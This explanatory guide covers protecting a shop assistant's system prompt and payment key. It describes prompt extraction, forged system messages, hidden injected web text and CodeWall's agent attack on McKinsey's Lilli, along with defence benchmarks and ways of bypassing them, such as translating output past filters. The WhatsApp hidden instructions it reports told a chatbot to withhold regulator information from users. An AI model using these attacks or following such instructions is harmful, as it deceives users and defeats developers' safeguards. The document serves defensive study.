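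Withholding a prompt from competitors usually gives a company only a modest advantage, because companies that build similar products tend to write similar instructions. There is a stronger case for withholding tool definitions that reveal unreleased features, but this is mostly a reason to keep those definitions out of the prompt until launch. If the company is testing a feature on real users, it has to accept that one of them may find the text.

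The best reason to withhold parts of a prompt is that some people want to get around the rules. OpenAI points out that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information can itself contain some of that information. The shop would have a milder version of this problem if its prompt listed the signs of refund fraud, since a fraudster who read the list could avoid them. Fraud checks work better when fraudsters don't know them, so they are an exception to the general advice against relying on secrecy. But a prompt is a poor place for such a list, because the model can repeat it. Code on the server can apply the same checks without showing them to the model, although a fraudster could still learn something from which refunds go through.

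Partial publication, such as Anthropic's, is a sensible compromise for most developers. However, readers may mistake the published part for the whole, as the shares for safety and tools suggest. A developer can avoid this by stating what kind of text it has left out. The shop could put the assistant's role, tasks and refund policy on its help pages and add that it does not publish the instructions on tone and tools.

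### Declining to reveal a prompt and denying that it exists

If the shop keeps part of its prompt private, customers may still ask about it. The assistant can truthfully refuse by saying "I can't share my instructions," but "I have no instructions" would be a lie. A customer who later sees the leaked prompt will then have good reason to distrust the assistant's other answers.

OpenAI tells its models to refuse rather than lie. In one example, a hidden instruction bans the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions include that word. Since "no" would be a lie and "yes" would reveal confidential text, the model should say that it can't help with the question. By default, the model should also neither confirm nor deny that confidential instructions exist. It may lie only as a last resort, when this is strictly necessary to protect something explicitly marked as confidential, or when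 a user is clearly acting in bad faith. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to a newer edition of the document, from December 2025, so details may have changed since the October text.

Anthropic says Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it can't say why, and should never deceive them in ways they would object to. Denying that instructions exist would seem to break the second rule, since a user who asks sincerely would presumably object to a false answer.

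Developers can make the model's task easier by marking which parts of the prompt it may share, as OpenAI encourages them to do. Without labels, OpenAI's models should treat the wording and full details of a developer's message as confidential, but may usually share basic facts such as which tools are available. In OpenAI's example, a customer service assistant for a company called Acme has one rule against granting refunds and another telling it to sound empathetic when it refuses them. The developer allows it to share the first rule but not the second. The shop can likewise label its publishable statements as shareable and its private ones as confidential, and leave the forbidden ones out of the prompt.

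Marking the whole prompt as confidential would be a mistake. In its Model Spec, OpenAI normally forbids its models to apply an instruction silently if that would mislead the user, but makes an exception for instructions the developer has explicitly marked as confidential. If the $100 limit carried that label, the assistant would have more freedom to give a customer a vague or misleading answer about a $150 refund. The customer needs to hear that the assistant can't approve the refund and that a member of staff might. Labels are also only requests to the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

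The shop's simplest option is to state openly that the assistant works under the shop's instructions. Most customers will assume so anyway, and the assistant then doesn't have to deny having instructions, only decline to recite them.

### Whether a prompt can be a trade secret

Withholding a prompt may not give a company legal protection against people who extract it. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The act does not treat reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) as improper. A developer who publishes a passage gives up this protection, but it is less clear whether an unpublished passage is protected when anyone can question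 the chatbot that uses it.

OpenEvidence, whose AI system answers medical questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts on February 26, 2025. PacerMonitor (2025) lists the case under the trade-secrets act. OpenEvidence alleged that the defendants made dozens of prompt injection attempts to obtain its system prompt and posed as a medical provider in Florida to gain access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). The complaint described the prompt as proprietary and extremely valuable. No court has found that these allegations are true.

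Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case on June 16, 2025. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, it argued that OpenEvidence had not shown access to any nonpublic information, and that questioning a chatbot through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence amended its complaint in August, then withdrew the suit in October after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could raise the claims again, and that it planned to press its allegations in another of its suits. The case ended without a decision on whether the prompt was a trade secret.

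The Doximity case did not supply one either. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claims, and Judge Richard Stearns then allowed its claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to go forward, along with Doximity's counterclaims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*. His ruling did not decide whether Doximity did what OpenEvidence alleged. *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court on October 15, 2026, that they had reached a settlement in principle. If they complete it, the court will probably never decide the remaining claims.

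Lawyers disagreed from the start about how strong the trade-secret claim was. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asked whether details that a model readily reveals can still qualify, and Bloomberg Law noted in March 2025 that if a model reveals information easily, that may indicate the information isn't secret. But the law requires only reasonable measures, and a company does not automatically lose a trade secret when someone steals it. A nondisclosure instruction in the prompt would be weak evidence of reasonable measures, because prompts with such instructions often leak. A developer would have a better argument if it also limited which employees could read the prompt, checked the assistant's answers for leaked text and forbade extraction in its terms of use.

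Those terms may be more useful than the trade-secret claim. A breach-of-contract claim rests on what the user agreed to, so the developer doesn't have to prove that the prompt was secret. But it is of little use against an anonymous stranger, and no lawsuit can make a leaked payment key safe to use again.

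## Keeping credentials, rules and the prompt under server control

The developer has to remove the payment key from the shop's prompt, but the assistant still has to issue refunds, which require the key. OWASP advises developers to keep credentials in systems that the model does not access directly. For the shop, that means keeping the key on a tool server that carries out refunds and whose files neither the model nor the customer can read.

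### How a tool uses a key the model never sees

Suppose a customer who has signed in asks for $40 back because an item in order 1047 arrived broken.

1. The host application authenticated the customer at sign-in. It keeps their customer number in a session, a record on the server that the browser can refer to but cannot edit.
2. The model returns a tool call with the name issue_refund, the order number and the amount.
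3. The host application adds the customer number from the session, checks that this customer may have this refund, and passes the request to the tool server.
4. The tool server proves its own identity to a secret store, a program that holds credentials, releases them only to approved programs and records each release. The store returns the payment key.
5. The tool server sends the refund request to the payment service with the key attached.
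6. From the payment service's reply, the tool server copies the status, the amount and the expected date into a short message, which the host application adds to the context.
7. The model tells the customer when to expect the money.

The model cannot reveal the key, because the key never enters its context. The customer number has to come from the session, because if the model supplied it as an argument, a customer could get the model to supply another customer's number.

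If the assistant also has a tool that reads files or runs code on the machine where the tool server keeps its key, the model could use that tool to fetch the key, so such tools should run on a separate machine. Hiding the key doesn't limit what it can do, so if the payment service offers restricted keys, the shop should use one that can issue refunds but cannot make other payments or list customers. The shop should also replace the old key as if it had leaked, because it has been in a prompt.

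### Cleaning results and errors

Secrets can return to the model's context through tool results. When a payment service rejects a request, some software includes the whole request in the error message, including the API key. A database error may contain the query and table names. Developers often pass errors to the model so it can correct its call, and the model may then repeat them to the customer. The tool server should instead write the details to a private log, with credentials removed, and return a short error code and a case number that staff can look up.

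Building each result from a list of permitted fields is safer than searching it for secrets to delete. If the payment service adds a field, the list excludes it automatically, but a search may miss it.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that error messages helped an AI agent break into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall, which sells automated security tests, directed the agent at Lilli on February 28, 2026. One part of the system inserted text from incoming requests into database commands. The agent made 15 attempts, and each error message revealed a little more about the structure of the command, until the database returned real data. The attack did not involve the model behind Lilli, and a tool server with error messages that reveal such details would have the same weakness.

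The server also has to clean the result before sending it out. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 third-party plugins that small businesses and other organizations use to add chatbots to their websites. The most widely used plugin sent each tool's arguments and raw output to the visitor's browser, including material the model would have left out of its answer. Anyone who inspected the browser's network traffic could read this data.

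### References in place of sensitive values

Sometimes the model must choose between sensitive items without needing to know what they are. For example, a customer with two saved cards may want the refund on the newer one. The host application can give the model two random strings, labelled "older card" and "newer card", and keep a private table that links each string to a real card. The model puts one string in its tool call, and the server looks up the card. Such a string is called an opaque reference because it contains no information about the value it stands for.

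The string has to be random. If it were a scrambled version of a customer's phone number and the scrambling method were public, an attacker could scramble every possible number until one matched. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, few enough for a computer to try them all.

The server should also accept a reference only from the customer and conversation it was created for. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the reference could use it like a credential. A customer with order number 1047 can guess that order 1048 exists, so the server has to check who owns the order each time. CodeWall says its agent also found a flaw of this kind in Lilli, and that the flaw helped the agent read individual employees' search histories.

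References don't help when the model needs the value itself. If a customer asks which address a parcel went to, the address has to enter the context. The shop can still limit this to the address on that customer's own order.

### Turning a rule into code

To enforce the $5,000 daily limit in OWASP's bank example, the bank's payment system adds the new transfer to the total the user has already sent that day. It accepts the transfer only if the amount is positive and the new total is no more than $5,000. A user who has sent $4,200 can send at most $800 more that day, even if they have manipulated the model.

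If the program compared only the transfer amount a with the limit, a user could send $5,000 as often as they liked. If two requests for $3,000 arrived together, the program might read the previous total T as zero for both, and the user would send $6,000. The database therefore has to check the total and record the transfer as one indivisible operation. The check should be in the payment system rather than the chatbot's code, so that transfers from the bank's website count towards the same total.

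The shop's $100 limit is similarly ambiguous, because "the assistant may refund at most $100" could apply to each request, each order or each customer. If it applies to each request, a customer can recover the whole price of a $300 order with three requests. If the shop chooses a limit per order, the server must check that a > 0 and R + a ≤ min(100, P), where P is the price paid, R is the amount already refunded and a is the new refund. The server must also check, at every call, that the customer is entitled to a refund on that order.

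When a request exceeds the limit, issue_refund should return a result such as "needs staff approval" so that the model can explain what happens next. The prompt still states the refund limit so that the model doesn't promise money the server will refuse. The host application can fill in that limit from the same setting the server uses; otherwise, the two figures will eventually differ.

Server code can enforce most access rules in the same way. Another prompt in OWASP's entry tells the model to refuse requests for information about other users. If the shop's find_order function searches only the orders of the customer in the session, it can't return anyone else's. The server can enforce the staff-only rule for export_customers by checking the employee's role.

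### Rules that stay in the prompt

Code can enforce a rule only if it can check from the available data whether someone is breaking it. A program can add up refunds, but it can't reliably judge whether a reply to an angry customer is patient enough, or whether a story about a broken vase is believable. Instructions on tone and judgement therefore stay in the prompt. Code can still limit the cost of a bad judgement by capping refunds, so a customer who lies convincingly about the vase gets no more than $100.

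Experiments by Kaya and colleagues suggest that prompts are better at keeping an assistant on topic than at protecting its tools. The researchers simulated a water-bottle shop's sales assistant on 11 models and sent it hostile messages as an ordinary user. The messages made the assistant write unrelated computer code in 10% of trials with a lenient prompt and in none with a stricter prompt that confined it to its role. The researchers also tried to make the assistant post a link of the attacker's choice to a company-wide chat channel, using a tool meant for short notices to a different channel. This worked in 37% of trials with the lenient prompt and 38% with the stricter one.

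The averages are a poor guide to any current model, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and their results differed enormously. Google's Gemini models failed the tool test every time, while OpenAI's almost never did. But the stricter prompt made no real difference to the tool test results for any of the three providers. Adding rules to the tool's own instructions helped more, cutting the success of the researchers' attacks by 40–75%.

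The developer had named the permitted channel in the instructions, but the tool accepted whichever channel the model supplied. Setting the channel in the tool's code would have prevented this misuse, because the model could not have supplied a different one. The same approach works whenever a parameter has only one correct value.

### Text that users can read without asking the model

Some developers send the prompt to the user's device, where the user can read it without extracting it from the model. Text that a web page hides from view still appears in the page's source code, and text stored in a phone app or downloadable package can also be read. Scrambling the text only delays a reader, because the program has to unscramble it on a device the user controls before sending it to the model.

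Four of the 17 plugins in the study exposed the website owner's system prompt in plain text. Another plugin had a worse flaw. It connected to OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which gave every visitor the owner's API key, the credential OpenAI uses to decide whom to bill. More than 130 websites were using that plugin in August 2024. The researchers reported the problem twice, but the developer only partly fixed it.

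Large companies make similar mistakes. On October 8, 2026, the privacy company Redact found hidden instructions for an AI in WhatsApp's public help pages. It then read all 545 pages that the help centre links to and counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them, according to its founder's account, *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026). Most were harmless. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting, mentions one about deaf users and another telling the AI not to discuss unreleased features.

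Two of the blocks were awkward for WhatsApp. One concerned users who could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number. The AI was to tell them how long automatic deletion takes, and not to recommend contacting a data protection regulator. The other applied when a user mentioned lawyers or courts, and barred the AI from referring to privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, even if the user had raised them first. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe says users may complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them that right.

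WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them in the pages. A spokesperson said the company wants its chatbots "not to offer legal advice". That explains the second note better than the first, since telling someone that a regulator exists is not really legal advice. The notes do not show how the chatbot answered such users.

Saltman reports that the notes were still there late on October 15 and gone by early on October 18. Copies saved by the Internet Archive still contain them. According to Infobae, WhatsApp did not say how long the notes had been public or whether other companies' chatbots had read them. A chatbot that looked up how to delete a WhatsApp account could have received the instructions along with the page, and might have followed them.

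The hidden text sat in a block of code named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", which fits WhatsApp's account. The company seems to have kept text for readers and text for the chatbot in the same documents, and at some point the software that builds the public pages stopped removing the chatbot text. The shop can avoid this by storing the two separately. Its website and app should send only the customer's message to the server, which adds the prompt. A developer can check for leaks by searching the page source, the app's files and the network traffic for a few distinctive phrases from the prompt.

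### Forged messages and false roles

Keeping the prompt on the server does not stop users from adding text that the model treats as the developer's. Some program has to store the conversation and resend it with every request. Eight of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, used on about 8,000 websites, left this to the visitor's browser and did not check the conversation history it sent back. A visitor could therefore alter the assistant's earlier replies or invent new ones. In seven of the eight, the visitor could also add messages in the system role, which models are trained to prioritize over the user's.

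The researchers tried this on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request for the system prompt succeeded on 1% of them. With a forged system message it succeeded on 56%, and with a forged assistant message on 55%. Together, the two methods obtained prompts from 219 sites. The researchers had no originals to compare them with, so they counted any answer with at least three sentences typical of a system prompt as a success. However, 76% of the recovered prompts closely followed the plugin's default templates or other known ones, which makes it unlikely that the models had invented many of them.

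The simulated sales assistant gives a more controlled comparison. The table shows results for five OpenAI models under the stricter prompt, with ten trials each. The researchers could not test forged system messages on Anthropic's and Google's models, which accept only one system message.

| Attacker's aim | Ordinary user message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|
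| Reveal the system prompt | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Write unrelated computer code | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Misuse the notification tool | 0% | 34% | 40% |

The newest of these models dates from 2025, and later ones may resist forged messages better. But a model cannot independently check who wrote a message. It relies on the role the host application attaches, and training it to respect the system role may make forged system messages more effective.

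The simplest remedy is for the host application to store the conversation history itself. The browser then sends only the new message, and the host application gives that message the user role, whatever role the browser labels it with.

If the browser has to keep the conversation history, the server can sign each message by computing a short code from the text and a secret key. When the message comes back, the server recomputes the code and checks that it matches. A visitor who changes the text can't produce the matching code without the key. The code must also cover the message's role, conversation and position, or a visitor could present a genuine message in the wrong role or place. Even then, a visitor can delete the latest messages and resume from an earlier point, so storing the history on the server is safer.

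Kaya and colleagues reported the problem to all eight developers in October 2024. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its server. Another replied that some customers' workflows depend on modifying messages. It added a warning to its logs but left the plugin vulnerable. The researchers saw no fix for this flaw from the other six.

Plugins can also give strangers' text too much authority without any forgery. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could collect website text for the chatbot without separating the owner's words from customers' reviews and comments. On 13 of 100 randomly chosen online shops, the chatbot could repeat details from such reviews. Seven plugins placed the collected text in the system role. In the simulation, a hostile comment on a product page could make the assistant run a search the attacker chose. This happened in 41% of trials when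 the plugin appended the page's text to a lenient system prompt, and in 13% when the text arrived as a tool result. The shop should therefore pass the delivery note on order 1047 to the model as part of find_order's result and never copy it into the system prompt.

### Protecting the stored prompt

Anyone who can edit the stored prompt doesn't need to forge messages. According to CodeWall, the system prompts for McKinsey's Lilli were in the same database that the agent had broken into, and the agent could write to that database as well as read it. CodeWall counted 95 sets of prompts and model settings, and says a single database command could have changed the instructions behind the answers that consultants used in client work. It does not claim to have changed any.

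McKinsey has confirmed only part of this account. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published on March 11, acknowledges a vulnerability that a security researcher reported and says the firm fixed it within hours. It also says that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence of access to client data. It does not mention the prompts. CodeWall's founder told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey had read and amended CodeWall's article before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the claim about writable prompts, but that doesn't mean it confirmed the claim.

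Whether a change to the prompt leaves a trace depends on how the developer stores it. A database can record every change, so CodeWall exaggerates when it writes that a modified prompt leaves no trace in any log. The shop can start by letting the host application's database account read the prompt but not edit it, since the application only needs to read it. An attacker who broke in through that account, as CodeWall's agent did at McKinsey, could then copy the prompt but not rewrite it.

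Prompt edits should require a separate account and a second person's approval. The store should keep every version, with its author and date, and the host application should record which version it used for each conversation. If the assistant starts giving odd advice, staff can see whether the prompt changed, restore the previous version and find the customers who received the advice. Many developers can get most of this by keeping the prompt with their source code, which usually already has a version history and a review process. But even a small wording change then has to wait for a software release.

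Tool definitions, help documents and the refund limit setting need the same protection. An attacker who can edit the limit doesn't need to deceive the model, because the server will enforce whatever limit is set.

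## Reducing leakage of the text that stays private

With the payment key, the discount and the staff-only rule removed, the prompt still contains text the shop would prefer to keep private, mainly the instructions on tone and the directions for using the tools. Several defences make this text harder to extract, some by changing the prompt or the model and others by checking the user's messages or the assistant's answers. None is reliable enough to protect a payment key, and some make the assistant noticeably worse at its job, which is hard to justify when a leak of the remaining text would cause little harm.

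### Instructions not to reveal the prompt

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to disclose it. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito judged such instructions inadequate in 2023, after extracting supposedly secret prompts from Claude and Bing Chat. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, found them effective, but tested only attacks they had written by hand.

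Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how much a defensive instruction reduces leakage. Zheng and colleagues tried to extract prompts they already knew from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Without a defence, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the original, where 1 is the maximum. A plain instruction lowered this only to 0.676, and for Claude the score rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. Li and colleagues added an instruction to a GPT-4o chatbot and reported that it weakened all six extraction methods they tried. The share of key terms recovered by their own method, ExtraHerO, fell from 50% to 15%.

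Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Li and colleagues also measured similarity of meaning, and ExtraHerO's score on that measure fell only from 81% to 73%. Averaged over the six methods, similarity fell from 60.4% to 56.2%, a relative drop of 7%, compared with 6% in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The average share of key terms recovered fell by more than half, from 19% to 9%. The instruction apparently kept the model from giving many specific names and rules, but not from describing its job in general terms. Similarity scores change little when those specifics are missing, because any two descriptions of the same job resemble each other. In this test, output2prompt recovered about 1% of the key terms and still scored 42% for similarity.

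Output2prompt and another method, PRSA, scored slightly higher with the instruction than without it. Both work from the assistant's ordinary descriptions of itself, which a rule against disclosure may leave largely unchanged. Li and colleagues also note that they did not adapt any of the attacks to the defence, so a user who changes approach after reading the refusals might recover more.

The benefit of a plain instruction varies between models. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, ran 59 attack queries from a public collection against 30 prompts written in the style of real applications. They counted an attack as successful if another model judged that the output preserved the prompt's meaning. A plain instruction cut the average success rate from 27% to 11% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 59% to 51% on GPT-4.1-mini. A decoy prompt placed before the real one raised the rate on GPT-4o-mini to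 32%.

Some developers put protective instructions both before and after the user's message. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this defense against LeakAgent, an automated attacker. The defense reduced the rate of exact copies of the system prompt from 89% to 22% on GPT-2, a very old model, but only from 95% to 93% on Qwen2.5.

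Zheng and colleagues got a better result from a longer, attack-aware instruction, which lists known kinds of extraction attempt and explains how to recognize and answer them. It lowered average similarity to 0.587, 18% below the undefended score. But the list appears to come from the researchers' own catalogue of attacks, so it might work less well against attacks they had not thought of. They do not report whether it made the models refuse more legitimate questions. The list also takes up space in every request and can leak. Yang and colleagues, who found such defence rules in a few leaked prompts, warn that the rules help attackers design requests to get around them.

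### Searching for a stronger instruction

Jawad and Brunel's method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM), automates the search for a good instruction. It leaves the original prompt P unchanged and adds a short passage S, the "shield", at the end. The search is a constrained optimization problem:

minimize L(P + S), subject to U(P + S) ≥ τ

Here L measures leakage, U measures how well the assistant still answers normal questions, and τ is the lowest acceptable value of U, such as 0.9.

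To calculate L, the researchers send the assistant 50 attack queries. For each answer, they find the longest sequence of words that also appears in the prompt in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps. Dividing its length by the length of the prompt gives a recovery score r between 0 and 1. They then combine the 50 scores:

L = (1/10) × ln(e^(10r₁) + … + e^(10r₅₀))

The exponentials give the highest scores most of the weight, so a shield does poorly if it stops 49 attacks but lets one recover the whole prompt. Even if all 50 attacks recover nothing, L is ln(50)/10, or about 0.39. The researchers suggest stopping the search once L is below 0.65 and U is at least 0.9. The limit on L is stricter than it looks if the attacks all do about equally well, since each could recover at most 26% of the prompt, but one attack could recover 64% if the other 49 recover nothing.

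To calculate U, the researchers compare the assistant's answers to normal questions with reference answers written by GPT-4o. For each question, they divide the shielded answer's similarity to the reference by the unshielded answer's similarity, then average the ratios. A language model writes five shields, receives the scores of the best ten so far, and writes five more, for ten rounds. A shield that lowers U below 0.9 receives a heavy penalty.

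The developer only needs query access to the model, and the finished shield adds little to the cost of a request. The table gives average success rates for the same 59 attack queries and 30 prompts. The search used none of these queries.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | PSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

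These rates are per query. A user who tries repeatedly would be more likely to succeed, especially by adapting each attempt to earlier answers, which this test did not allow.

The shields seem to have done little harm to normal use, as U, the measure of usefulness, ranged from 99.7% to 114.8% of its unshielded level. But a rule against leaking is unlikely to improve an assistant's normal work by almost 15%, so the measure is evidently rough and could miss some unnecessary refusals. The search takes many queries, and developers should repeat it after changing the prompt or the model. Jawad and Brunel also caution that a shield may not work against kinds of attack the search didn't include.

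### Directing the model's attention to the instruction

Yang and colleagues looked inside three small open models to find out why instructions fail. When a model generates a token, it assigns a weight, known as attention, to each earlier token in the context. A higher weight gives that token more influence on the output. The researchers compared the average attention on the defensive instruction, A_def, with the average attention on the attacker's message, A_adv:

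defence attention ratio = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

The ratio tended to be lower when attacks succeeded, even at the first token of the answer. The researchers call this shift "attention drift". The attacker's tokens start with slightly higher raw scores, perhaps because they are more relevant to the answer the model is about to give. The model then converts the scores into attention weights with an exponential function, which enlarges the difference.

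Their defence, Attention Re-Anchoring (AREA), adds a "soft prompt" after the instruction. This is a short series of trained vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model receives in the same form as it receives words. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model itself unchanged. It minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

1. The first is lower when the first token of the answer puts more attention on the defensive instruction than on the user's message.
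2. The second is lower when the model is more likely to answer an attack with a fixed refusal. The researchers used only 20 example attacks for this part.
3. The third is lower when the answers to normal questions stay close to those of the undefended assistant.

AREA may work mainly by making the refusal more likely, since its second loss trains the refusal directly. Its success therefore does not prove that attention drift causes leaks.

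The developer needs the model's weights to train the vectors and must be able to insert the vectors into the model's input. A developer who uses a model through an API can't do this alone, so Yang and colleagues assume that the platform hosting the application will install AREA.

### Replacing the text

The model cannot copy the prompt's wording if it is not in the context. Several methods replace the text with something that affects the answers in much the same way. ProxyPrompt, as Jawad and Brunel describe it, finds substitute vectors that work for normal questions but mean nothing to anyone who extracts them. Prompt obfuscation also trains a substitute for the original text. SysVec removes the text from the input and instead adds vectors to the model's calculations at an intermediate layer. Developers generally need the model's weights for these methods too.

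Yang and colleagues compared prompt obfuscation and SysVec with AREA and with PromptKeeper, which checks the model's answers. They used 50 prompts, 200 attack queries for each model and about 100 normal questions for each prompt. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of normal answers (higher is better) | Consistency with undefended answers (higher is better) |
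|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

Prompt obfuscation and SysVec stopped almost all the leakage (the lowest possible score is 1), but they made the assistant much less useful. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to the substitutes learning from a limited set of examples. A long prompt covers situations the examples leave out, and the substitute may fail to reproduce the original behaviour in those situations.

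A test on three agents built around a larger model, Qwen3-30B, supports this explanation. Prompt obfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent with a short persona, but it considerably degraded that of an agent with many complex rules and made a third unreliable at searching its knowledge base. The shop's assistant has rules and tools, so it is more like the two agents that obfuscation harmed. With AREA, all three agents worked about as well as with no defence. The researchers did not test SysVec because the agents' software provided no way to inject vectors into the model.

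The methods also take time to prepare. On one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre processor, AREA took about 9 minutes per prompt, SysVec took 12 to 30, and prompt obfuscation took 31 to 39. Nine minutes is tolerable for a platform with a few prompts, but the developer has to repeat the training whenever the prompt changes.

These results come from the team that developed AREA, which had a strong incentive to tune its own method carefully. But the team also tested AREA against adaptive attacks, which many evaluations of defences omit. Queries designed to defeat AREA achieved leakage scores of only 1.00 to 1.34. In a harder test, an AI attacker revised its queries repeatedly, and the researchers selected the best ones by comparing the answers with the true prompt. After 90 rounds, the output's similarity to the prompt had risen to about 0.67, close to the level that an instruction alone allowed in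 the main comparison. Most of the leaked text was paraphrase. A real attacker could not select queries this way, and when the AI attacker could see only the answers, leakage rose only mildly.

Even a perfect substitute would hide only the wording, not the rules that customers can infer from the assistant's behaviour.

### Models trained to put developers first

AI companies can also train a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text returned by tools. Zheng and colleagues trace this scheme to the "instruction hierarchy" that Wallace and colleagues described in 2024. A shop gets the benefit by choosing a model trained this way. Fine-tuning a model for a single application is rarely practical because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a platform often uses the same model for many services, and fine-tuning it for one could make the others worse.

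Such training makes a nondisclosure instruction more useful but does not replace it. If the developer has not asked for secrecy, a request to see the prompt does not conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. The ranking also depends on the host application labelling each message correctly, which is why forged system messages were so effective against the website plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied.

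Recent results are mixed. In the experiment by Serpa and colleagues, leading models resisted extraction better than most, but two of GPT-5's successors did worse than GPT-5. In the defence test by Zheng and colleagues, a plain instruction lowered similarity for GPT-5.2 only from 0.783 to 0.754, although OpenAI wants its models to give developers' instructions priority. Neither experiment shows how much training models to prioritise those instructions helps, because neither compares versions of one model with and without it. It makes sense for developers to test the model version they use and test again after an upgrade.

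### Checking answers before users see them

An output filter compares each answer with the system prompt and blocks the answer if the two share too much text. A common version blocks any answer that contains five consecutive words from the prompt. The host application already has both texts, so the filter works with any model and takes very little time.

The filter works well against direct copying. Jawad and Brunel found that it cut the attack success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 59% to 3%. When they repeated the queries but asked for the output in another language, the filter reduced the rate only from 59% to 48%, and on GPT-5-mini from 35% to 32%. A French translation of an English prompt contains almost none of the original five-word sequences, and the user can translate it back. A paraphrase gets past the filter for the same reason. PSM kept the rate between 3% and 9% in the same translation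 test, probably because it changes how the model responds.

Nayan and colleagues also found that a filter removes wording better than meaning. In tests with two automated attackers and four models, the filter cut the rate of exact copies from 73–95% to 0–19%, but the recovered texts still scored between 0.33 and 0.63 for similarity of meaning.

A filter can also block good answers. The shop's prompt includes its refund policy, and an accurate answer about refunds may well repeat five words of it. The shop should apply the filter only to sentences it wants to keep private. Even then, the filter may confirm a user's guesses. If the assistant can repeat other harmless phrases but the filter blocks one, that phrase is probably in the prompt. Exact matching is more useful for detecting a canary, a random string that a developer plants to reveal leaks, because no ordinary answer would contain it.

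*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) proposes a statistical check for leaks that does not depend on shared wording between the answer and the prompt. It calculates how likely the model was to produce a given answer and compares the result with the range for answers that leak nothing. If the answer falls outside this range, the system generates a new one with a dummy prompt in place of the real one, so the new answer can't repeat the real prompt. The user receives an answer instead of a refusal, which gives away less about what triggered the check.

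The developer needs the likelihoods, which not every hosted model returns, and enough control to generate a second answer. The dummy prompt does not contain the shop's instructions, so a customer whose question triggers a false alarm may get an answer that ignores the refund policy.

Results for PromptKeeper differ widely between studies. Nayan and colleagues found that, with PromptKeeper in place, exact copies appeared in at most 1% of cases and similarity was at most 0.22. Yang and colleagues measured a leakage score of 5.85 on Llama-3.1-8B, hardly better than with an instruction alone, and about 2.5 on two other models. They also found that normal answers were poor on all three models.

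The two teams used different models and measures. Nayan and colleagues tested only two automated attacks, while Yang and colleagues used automated attacks, handwritten ones and queries collected from online communities. Yang and colleagues argue that answers to real prompts vary so much that harmless and leaking ones overlap in likelihood. A check that cannot separate the two will miss leaks and reject good answers, as happened in their test. Nayan and colleagues do not report PromptKeeper's effect on normal answers, so they may have missed a similar problem. Both teams were presenting defences that compete with PromptKeeper.

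### Checking messages before the model sees them

A developer can instead try to detect extraction attempts before they reach the model. Detectors built for other kinds of attack do this poorly. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, on their extraction queries, and it caught only 38.3% of them. DataSentinel is designed to detect attempts to redirect the model to another task, which extraction queries often don't contain.

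Nayan and colleagues designed AdvGuard to catch attackers who spread their attempts over many harmless-looking messages. It works in three stages:

1. A small language model gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1. AdvGuard blocks the message if the score is above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided that the similarity exceeds a threshold. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request builds up a large group of linked messages. AdvGuard adds up the similarities within each group, and a statistical test looks for unusually high totals.
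3. A neural network examines the pattern of links in each suspicious group. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The third stage exists because honest users also send linked messages, for example when a customer asks about the same missing parcel in several ways. Someone revising a long text sends even more of them.

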